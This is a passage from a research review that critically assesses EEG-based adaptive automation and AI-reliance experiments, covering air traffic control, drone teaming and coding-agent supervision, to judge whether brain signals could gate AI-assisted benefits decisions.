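A pause button would be much simpler than an EEG gate. In a second experiment, Bailey and colleagues let some students press a key that automated the tracking task for ten seconds, the average length of an automated period in the EEG experiment. These students managed fuel worse than their yoked partners, whose task switched at the same times but not by their own choice. They also rated their workload at 73.5, compared with 60.5 for their partners and 58.6 for the EEG group in the first experiment.

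Bailey and colleagues see the lower workload as an advantage of the brain-based system. But the yoked students in the two experiments reported workloads of 60.5 and 63.3, nearly as low as the EEG group's. The advantage seems to come from not having to decide when to hand over the task, and a timer would spare people that decision too.

The experiment suggests that officials might not use a pause button when they need it. Most students kept the tracking task automated only about 7% of the time, despite their high workload. But asking for ten seconds of relief from steering is different from asking for a break between letters, so the office would have to test a button in its own setting.

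### A radar display for student controllers

Aricò and colleagues used a more realistic task. Twelve students near the end of a three-year course in air traffic control handled simulated traffic while wearing nine electrodes. The researchers calibrated the classifier on each student just before the test.

Each student then worked through two 15-minute scenarios in random order, one with the EEG system and one with the ordinary display. Traffic was easy for the first five minutes, increased over the next five and was hard for the last five. When the 30-second average of the workload score crossed the student's threshold, the display switched to showing only critical alerts, hid aircraft irrelevant to the controller's area, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, and marked a possible collision with a shrinking box.

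| Comparison | Finding | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Display changes in hard and easy periods | More in hard periods | 0.04 |
| Response times with and without the system | Faster with it | 0.045 |
| Self-rated workload with and without the system | Not significantly different | 0.068 |
| EEG workload in hard periods, with and without the system | Lower with it | 0.04 |
| EEG workload in easy periods, with and without the system | Not significantly different | 0.95 |
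| EEG workload in easy and hard periods, without the system | Higher in hard periods | 0.03 |
| EEG workload in easy and hard periods, with the system | Not significantly different | 0.65 |

The faster responses are the most relevant result because response times do not depend on the EEG. These times measured how quickly students completed actions on the screen, such as handing an aircraft to the next controller, adjusted for the number of aircraft they had accepted. They did not measure whether students overlooked a conflict between aircraft, so the faster responses do not show that students controlled traffic more safely.

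The statistical evidence is also weak. None of the results has a p-value below about 0.007, the threshold under a strict correction for seven tests. This correction is probably too severe for related tests, but a single result with a p-value of 0.045 from 12 people still needs replication. Aricò and colleagues say that the workload ratings confirmed the EEG results, although the ratings did not differ significantly.

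Even if the improvement is real, the experiment can't show that the EEG contributed to it. There was no control condition in which the display changed at random times, and no group used the modified display throughout. Highlighting the aircraft that is calling would probably help a controller at any time. Aricò and colleagues argue that permanent help could reduce workload too much, but they did not test this. A rule that changed the display when the number of aircraft passed a limit might have worked just as well.

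There are also several possible explanations for why the display changed more often in hard periods. Hard traffic always came last, so fatigue or a drifting signal could have raised the scores. Controllers also tend to talk more when traffic is heavy, and speech affects the EEG.

Four of the researchers are named on the patent for the classifier. The paper lists BrainSigns, a university spin-off, among its affiliations but declares no potential commercial conflicts of interest. This is another reason to want an independent replication.

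Some of the earlier systems that Aricò and colleagues cite in support provide weaker evidence than their summary suggests. They write that four air traffic controllers performed better in a 2014 experiment by Abbass and colleagues, which combined EEG with information about the traffic, but later explain that the improvement appeared in questionnaire responses and was not statistically significant. With four people, even a large benefit could go undetected. They also cite a simulation of a naval command centre as showing that EEG-triggered automation reduced workload. *Evaluation of an EEG-workload model in the Aegis simulation environment* describes that work, which had five participants, as a first step towards a closed loop.

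### Professional controllers with too little to do

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, studied underload, which is probably a more common problem for people who supervise a reliable AI system. Fourteen professional Italian controllers supervised simulated traffic at Munich airport for 45 minutes with automation fixed at a high level, and for another 45 minutes with automation set to high or low every five minutes based on their EEG.

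If the EEG suggested low vigilance, the system gave the controllers more to do. They had to accept new aircraft themselves, resolve conflicts that the computer would otherwise have resolved, and watch a larger area. Questions about the traffic also appeared on the screen. When vigilance seemed to recover, the system returned the work to the computer.

The average vigilance score, on a scale of about 0 to 1, was 0.51 with the adaptive system and 0.42 with fixed automation (p = 0.002). The share of time that the classifier labelled as low vigilance fell from 60% to 39%. The same classifier was used both to control the adaptive system and to measure vigilance, which makes these results weaker evidence that the system helped.

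That classifier may not have measured vigilance. Di Flumeri and colleagues calibrated it on 15 minutes of passive monitoring, labelling the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. It could have learned any change over those 15 minutes, including a gradual change in electrode contact. The calibration data also had no examples of controllers doing more manual work. Their EEG might have resembled the "high vigilance" recordings simply because they were doing something.

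EEG, not eye tracking, determined the level of automation and therefore when controllers got more work. At the low level of automation, the system used eye tracking to help highlight aircraft that a controller had not looked at for some time. The researchers also used it to measure where controllers looked, as an outcome. Because the experiment changed the EEG-based switching, the highlighting, the manual tasks and the questions together, it can't show how much each contributed.

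Controllers looked at new aircraft sooner in the adaptive scenario (p = 0.045), though typically within four or five seconds in both scenarios. This might reflect greater alertness, but they also had to accept new aircraft manually when automation was low, which gave them a reason to look. The other eye-tracking result, on how often the gaze paused (fixations), is harder to interpret. Di Flumeri and colleagues planned to treat more frequent fixations as a sign of vigilance. Fixations were slightly less frequent with the adaptive system, which the researchers then interpreted as more careful looking.

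Ratings of workload and mind wandering did not differ significantly between the scenarios. Di Flumeri and colleagues did not measure performance, although they say in the abstract that performance measures supported the results. They explain that controllers had no manual actions to assess under high automation. They could have planted faults for controllers to find, as Bailey and colleagues did with the gauges.

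They acknowledge that lowering automation at random times would also have reduced the decline in vigilance, though they expect a smaller effect than with EEG. Testing a timer would be easy, because their system changed the automation level only at five-minute intervals. If five minutes of manual work in every fifteen kept controllers as attentive as the EEG system did, the electrodes would be unnecessary. Four of the authors, including Di Flumeri and Aricò, worked for BrainSigns, which this paper does declare.

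### From sharing tasks to holding decisions

The table compares the experiments by their results on measures other than EEG.

| Study | Participants | What the EEG changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman | 18 with performance data | Who did the tracking | Positive feedback | 8% less error |
| Prinzel and colleagues, 2001 | 36 in three groups | Who did the tracking | Yoked and random switches | Less error, lower rated workload |
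| Bailey and colleagues | 36 in two groups | Who did the tracking | Yoked switches | No significant difference in performance or workload |
| Aricò and colleagues | 12 | Radar display | Ordinary display | Faster responses, no significant difference in rated workload |
| Di Flumeri and colleagues | 14 | Level of automation | Fixed high automation | Earlier looks at new aircraft, performance not measured |

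These studies make it plausible that EEG can help decide when to simplify a display or move a task between a person and a computer. Only the two studies with yoked controls tested whether the person's own EEG mattered, and their results conflict. None of the studies tested whether people made better judgements about a machine's decisions.

Moving a task to a computer is also safer when the computer does that task well. In the tracking experiments, the computer's job was to relieve the person, and Freeman scored only the periods when students were steering. The office, by contrast, employs officials because the AI system makes mistakes. A benefit from handing over a tracking task is therefore weak evidence about what to do with a claim when its reviewer is overloaded.

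The experiments suggest that a hold is the wrong response to disengagement. The NASA system and the one tested by Di Flumeri and colleagues both gave people more to do when engagement or vigilance fell, whereas a hold gives them less. The nearest equivalent in the office would be to ask a disengaged official to decide the next few claims before seeing the AI system's answer. This would keep the official involved and might reduce automation bias, but it would slow the work, and these experiments did not test it.

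*Classifying visuomotor workload in a driving simulator* (Dijksterhuis, de Waard and colleagues, 2013) describes a closer parallel, an experiment on overload that Kohlmorgen and colleagues ran on real roads. Drivers did a demanding mental task while an EEG classifier estimated their workload and switched a further task on and off. This improved their performance on the mental task. Withholding the extra task is somewhat like holding the next letter until an overloaded official catches up. However, removing the task at random times would also have freed some attention, so the EEG-based timing may not account for all of the improvement.

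The extra task in the car imitated using the vehicle's electrical devices, which a driver can usually leave alone for a minute. But holding letters keeps claimants waiting and adds to the backlog. Holding them would be justified only if a trial showed that officials review the held letters better afterwards, and that this benefit outweighs the delay and any extra mistakes they make while catching up.

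## Testing EEG signals when the AI gives wrong advice

In the flight and air traffic experiments, automation took over part of a person's work. Officials in the benefits office instead have to decide whether to accept an AI system's answer. A few recent experiments recorded EEG while people judged an AI system's answers. They provide more direct evidence about AI decisions than the adaptive automation experiments do, but none of them used EEG to pause or reroute a decision while people were working.

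### Hard pictures and wrong advice

In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (2024), Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues asked people to identify objects in noisy pictures. Participants had six seconds to choose one of four answers. The picture then reappeared with the AI's answer highlighted, and they chose again. The AI was right for 80% of the pictures at every level of difficulty. For half the pictures, it also showed a heat map of the areas that had influenced its answer.

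The researchers estimated workload during the first choice, before the advice appeared, by dividing theta power at a frontal electrode by alpha power at a parietal one. A clustering algorithm then sorted each person's pictures into low-workload and high-workload groups. Of the pictures the researchers classed as easy or hard, 79% fell into the matching workload group.

On low-workload pictures, people were about as accurate as the AI system, and with its advice they did better than either alone. On high-workload pictures, they were much less accurate than the AI, even with its advice. When the advice was wrong, their odds of correctly keeping their own answer were about a tenth of those on low-workload pictures (odds ratio 0.10, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.21). Their use of correct advice did not change significantly.

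The paper reports that the heat maps had no significant effect on resisting wrong advice or adopting correct advice. It gives the same odds ratio, interval and p-value for both, so one of the two results is probably a copying error. A separate analysis of accuracy also found no clear benefit, though it does not rule out a modest one on high-workload pictures.

The scoring probably exaggerates the effect of workload. If a person's first answer was wrong and the AI system gave a different wrong answer, adopting the advice counted as overreliance, but keeping the first answer did not count at all. Suppose someone receives 12 pieces of wrong advice and adopts three of them, however many of their first answers were right. If all 12 first answers were right, they correctly reject the other nine and score 75%. If only four were right, they correctly reject three, the remaining six cases are not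 counted, and they score 50%.

In this example, the odds fall from 3 to 1, in proportion to the accuracy of the first answers. Accuracy could hardly fall to a tenth with only four options, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole result.

The experiment supports the idea that workload affects how much people rely on advice, and that an EEG reading taken before the advice appears can indicate when someone is more likely to follow wrong advice. But high workload here mostly means that the picture was hard to recognise. A person who can't tell a boat from an aircraft has good reason to follow a system that is right four times out of five. On the high-workload pictures, people would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer the system gave. A gate that withheld the advice would have left them with their own, worse answers, and a pause would not have made the picture clearer.

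Zhang and colleagues did not test such a gate, or whether EEG predicted overreliance better than participants' own confidence, which they recorded but left out of the analysis. They recruited 45 people and excluded those with more than ten incomplete responses, which left 34. The people excluded may have included some of the most overloaded. Each person took part only once, so the experiment can't show whether the workload measure would work on another day.

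### Simulated teams with a misleading AI

In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) used EEG to change decisions, but only in a simulation after the experiment. Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the view from a flying drone. When an object appeared on the ground, they had 2.5 seconds to decide whether it was a target. A marker around the object showed the AI system's classification, red for a target and blue for a non-target. Participants knew the AI could be wrong. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

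In half of the blocks, the researchers halved the light to imitate night and called this high workload. People were slower and less accurate in the dim scenes. The main results come from the dim scenes in which the AI system was wrong, and the published accuracies show roughly how common these were. The majority vote of eight-person teams was right in 99.00% of scenes when the AI system was right, 42.65% when it was wrong and 89.35% overall. The share of scenes with wrong advice was therefore about

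(99.00 − 89.35)/(99.00 − 42.65) ≈ 0.17

or about 26 of the 150 dim scenes.

The participants worked alone, and a computer later combined their answers to simulate every possible team of two, four, six or eight. The table gives the average accuracy for teams of eight in dim scenes.

| Method | AI system wrong | All scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| Answers weighted by stated confidence | 54.4% | 91.1% |
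| EEG predictions weighted by EEG confidence | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| Equal mix of stated confidence and EEG | 63.2% | 93.3% |
| Best individual in each team | 82.6% | 91.0% |

When the AI system was wrong, the EEG method beat the majority vote by almost 26 points. A real team would not know in which scenes the AI was wrong, so the last column is more relevant to everyday use. In that column, EEG alone was barely better than stated confidence, and combining the two was 2.3 points better than stated confidence alone.

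Baker and colleagues had predicted that the EEG method would also beat the best individual, but it fell 14 points short when the AI system was wrong. The best individual's score of 82.6% is inflated because the simulation used the correct answers to identify that person. Still, if some people consistently resist wrong advice, an office could find them with planted cases, without EEG.

### From EEG to a team decision

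The EEG score entered the decision in five steps:

1. Software took the EEG from 0.2 seconds before the marker appeared to 0.8 seconds after, having removed eye and muscle activity.
2. For each of the 32 electrodes, it calculated the average, maximum and variance of the signal, and its theta, alpha and beta power.
3. A separate classifier for each person predicted whether that person's answer to the scene was correct.
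4. The classifier's certainty, measured as the scene's distance from the boundary between "correct" and "incorrect", became a weight between 0 and 1.
5. The computer added up the team's weighted predictions for "target" and for "non-target" and chose the larger total.

The paper does not explain how a prediction of "correct" or "incorrect" in step 3 became a vote for "target" or "non-target" in step 5. The obvious way is to keep a person's answer if the classifier predicted it was correct and reverse it otherwise. Suppose Ana and Ben answer "non-target" and Cem answers "target". The classifiers predict that Ana is wrong, with a weight of 0.7, and that Ben and Cem are right, with weights of 0.2 and 0.4. Reversing Ana's answer gives "target" a total of 1.1 against 0.2 for "non-target", which overturns the majority.

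If the simulation worked this way, its decisions still depended on people's answers, although Baker and colleagues describe them as purely neural. Alternatively, the classifiers may have learned to recognise targets directly. This would fit Baker and colleagues' explanation that the brain still registered a target when the person followed the AI system's wrong advice. As support, they report that average EEG responses differed between targets and non-targets even when people answered wrongly. But an average difference does not show that a classifier can recover the right answer from a single scene.

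The paper is also inconsistent about what the classifiers used. In one passage they rely on signs of effort at frontal and motor electrodes, and in another they rely on an early visual response about 0.27 seconds after the marker appeared.

A more serious doubt is that the team simulation appears to involve a form of data leakage. Baker and colleagues applied each person's finished classifier to all of that person's valid trials, which, as the procedure is written, include trials used to train it. They had followed good practice when choosing features and settings by cross-validation, using only the training part of each round to select features.

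This matters because incorrect answers were scarce, but the training sets had equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. People were wrong in about 16% of dim scenes, and roughly 60% of those mistakes occurred when the AI system was wrong. If the researchers balanced the data by discarding correct answers, the classifiers probably trained on most of the mistakes they later had to recognise. An accuracy of 68.3% does not suggest that they had memorised everything, but their accuracy on data not used in training is unknown. Even a test on new data from the same session would not show whether the method works a week later.

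The simulation produced over 11.7 million team decisions, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. With 17 people and about 26 scenes, the 68.3% is based on at most about 440 individual answers. Two random teams of eight from the same 17 people share almost four members on average, yet the statistical tests treated such teams as separate observations and produced a t-value of 245. Simulating more teams makes the result more exact for these 17 people but gives little information about anyone else.

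The workload result is also hard to apply to an office because dimming the scene made objects harder to see, much like the noise in the Munich pictures, but gave people no extra work. An official who has to answer messages while reviewing claims can be overloaded even when the text is easy to read.

### The proposed interlock

Baker and colleagues suggest flagging decisions in which a team agrees with the AI system but its members' brain signals contradict it. The flag could trigger a "safety interlock" or ask the team to think again. They neither built nor tested such an EEG gate, and a real team might not change its mind in the right direction.

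The published accuracies still give a rough idea of how often such an interlock would be useful. The calculation that gives 17% for wrong advice also implies that the EEG vote was right in about 96% of dim scenes when the AI system was right, compared with 99% for the majority vote. The EEG vote must therefore have contradicted a correct majority in at least 2.9% of those scenes.

Suppose the benefits office had the same rates, its AI system was wrong in 20 of 1,000 decisions, and the interlock held every decision on which the two votes differed. Among the 980 correct decisions, it would hold at least 28 that the team had judged correctly. It could usefully hold at most 11 of the 20 wrong ones, because the majority would already have caught the others. It might also hold up to ten decisions where the team had rejected correct advice. False holds would therefore outnumber useful ones even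 if the classifiers worked as well as reported. The office would also need eight officials wearing headsets to review each letter.

### A brain response to noticed errors

An error-related potential is a brief EEG response that occurs after a person notices an error, their own or a machine's. A gate using this response would act when someone seems to have noticed a mistake, rather than when their workload suggests they might miss one. Developers usually look for the response in the first second after an event, such as a robot's movement, so they need to know exactly when the event occurred.

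*Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* describes an early demonstration in which people watched a cursor jump around a grid. The size of the EEG response depended on how far each jump departed from what they expected. In 2017, researchers at MIT and Boston University used the signal live with a robot that sorted objects into two bins. If the EEG suggested that the person watching had noticed a wrong choice, the robot switched to the other bin. Detecting an error was enough to identify the right action because there were only two options. A benefits letter could have the wrong amount, date or rule, and the signal would not show which.

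Detecting the response in a single event is difficult. In the dialogue study, the researchers first calibrated a classifier on cursor jumps for each of the two people tested. In cross-validation within one recording session, the classifiers were 67.4% and 64.1% accurate, above the 56.2% needed to rule out guessing.

Lu and colleagues count detecting error-related potentials among the especially hard tasks in their benchmark. Their pretrained networks scored close to chance on potentials from new people and about as badly on new events from people in the training data, where the best balanced accuracy was 0.540.

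Suppose an official in the benefits office reviews 1,000 decisions, 20 of which are wrong, and notices 18 of the wrong ones. A detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 65% would flag about 12 of those 18, along with about 344 other decisions. The 12 correct flags would add little if the official was going to reject those decisions anyway. The signal could be more useful when a machine acts faster than someone can press a button, or when a person notices a problem but accepts the machine's advice anyway.

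### Why a missed error gives no signal

The EEG response depends on a mismatch between what happened and what the person's brain treats as right. If an official skips the line with the wrong income figure, the figure causes no mismatch. If the official reads the line but misremembers the income limit, the wrong refusal looks correct, so there is still no mismatch. A better headset could not help in either case, because there would be no response to record.

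A person may notice an error without being able to report it. Baker and colleagues cite research in which people sensed their own error before they had finished responding, and their explanation of their own results assumes that the brain registers some targets that the person then dismisses. A detector might pick up such unspoken doubt in an official. But the official must still have taken in the relevant fact and have some reason to expect a different answer.

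An EEG response to the AI system's answer also does not show that the answer is wrong. In *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias* (Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues, 2025), 34 people judged whether faces were real or AI-generated, then saw what they believed was an AI system's independent judgement, but the researchers had programmed it to disagree with each person on a quarter of the trials. The average EEG differed between agreement and disagreement, and the difference was largest, at about 3 microvolts, 0.7 seconds after the answer appeared.

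The participants were right only about 50% of the time, so their disagreement with the machine did not indicate whether it was wrong. The EEG response may also have reflected surprise, because disagreement was less common than agreement. Its timing and size depended on whether the person had judged the face real or fake, which would make a fixed trigger harder to use. In its assessment, the journal eLife calls the theoretical framework and experimental design incomplete, partly because the task structure is unclear.

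A computer could have detected every disagreement without EEG by comparing the participant's answer with the AI system's. Roeder and colleagues did not test a trigger, but their design suggests a simple alternative in which officials record their own decision before seeing the AI system's, and software sends any case where the two differ to a colleague. EEG would add information only if officials saw the AI system's answer first and did not voice their doubts.

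### EEG during conversation with an AI system

Timing is harder in dialogue because a mistake can emerge gradually over several words. The 2026 dialogue study tested this with four men, two for workload and two for agreement, after calibrating a classifier for each.

To train the workload classifiers, two participants alternated between silent subtraction and rest. The classifiers were 67.8% and 81.0% accurate on that task. The participants then played a ten-round spelling game in which a voice agent gave them increasingly difficult words and judged their spelling. One participant's workload score rose steadily. The other's peaked around round seven and then fell, and its upward trend was not statistically significant.

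The score may have risen because harder words increased workload, but those words came later and were usually longer, so time on task and jaw movements could also explain the rise. The researchers removed components that looked like muscle activity, which reduces the effect of jaw movements but may not eliminate it. They suggest that the second participant disengaged when the words became too hard. If so, a gate based only on high workload would have classified his disengagement as recovery.

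The researchers had the voice agent misjudge the spelling in rounds four and seven so that they could later apply an error classifier, but this paper does not report such a test. One of these errors coincided with the second participant's workload peak, so the peak may partly reflect his reaction to being wrongly marked. Data from one person cannot confirm this.

The other two participants heard the agent complete sentences with expected or unexpected words. The researchers applied the agreement classifiers calibrated on cursor jumps, but the output fluctuated throughout the conversation and showed no clear response to those words. It also fluctuated between events in the cursor task, so the researchers did not test the dialogue output statistically. A gate that used this output continuously could trigger at almost any moment, so it would need another way to identify when the AI had said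 something worth checking.

The signal may also respond to surprise rather than error, so it could miss a fluent wrong answer that doesn't surprise the reader. One of the unexpected sentences, for example, was "While eating the soup, Ariel could taste the mold", which is surprising but not false.

### Looking engaged and checking the work

Even a gate that detected engagement perfectly would work only if engaged people checked the right things. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of 36 people supervising a coding agent. They recorded gaze, heart activity, breathing, typing and cursor movements, but not EEG. In some tasks, the agent's code had a "silent" defect that passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. For example, one billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

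Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They went beyond the required automatic check in 65 of the 71 tasks. The counts for all 71 tasks show that the problem was often what they checked.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did any additional checking | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
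| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it after such a check | 26 |

(They fixed two more defects in other ways.) In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Someone doing this could be alert, busy and absorbed in the task, so an EEG engagement index might not distinguish them from someone testing whether a refund reduced the bill.

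Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish successful from failed tasks. When the researchers pooled everyone's data, people made fewer gaze fixations per minute in successful tasks, but this pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed another. The reversal is a reason not to use one engagement threshold for everyone. These results don't show that EEG would fail too, and averages over whole tasks could hide brief lapses.

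Typing gave a clearer result. Participants spent about 62% of the time without typing in successful tasks and 43% in failed ones, perhaps because they stopped to read and think. They also spent almost twice as long on the successful tasks, though some of that time probably went into fixing the defect after they found it. A system that treated pauses in typing as disengagement could therefore interrupt the most careful reviewers.

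Skill probably mattered as well. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Visible failures may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved just six people, so the decline needs replication. If it is real, planted errors could keep officials attentive, but the office would have to plant them often.

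Participants recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four of the study's 43 failures, and apparently never recognised it in the other 39. This puts a rough limit on what an error-related potential could have caught, because even a perfect detector of consciously noticed errors would have missed those 39.
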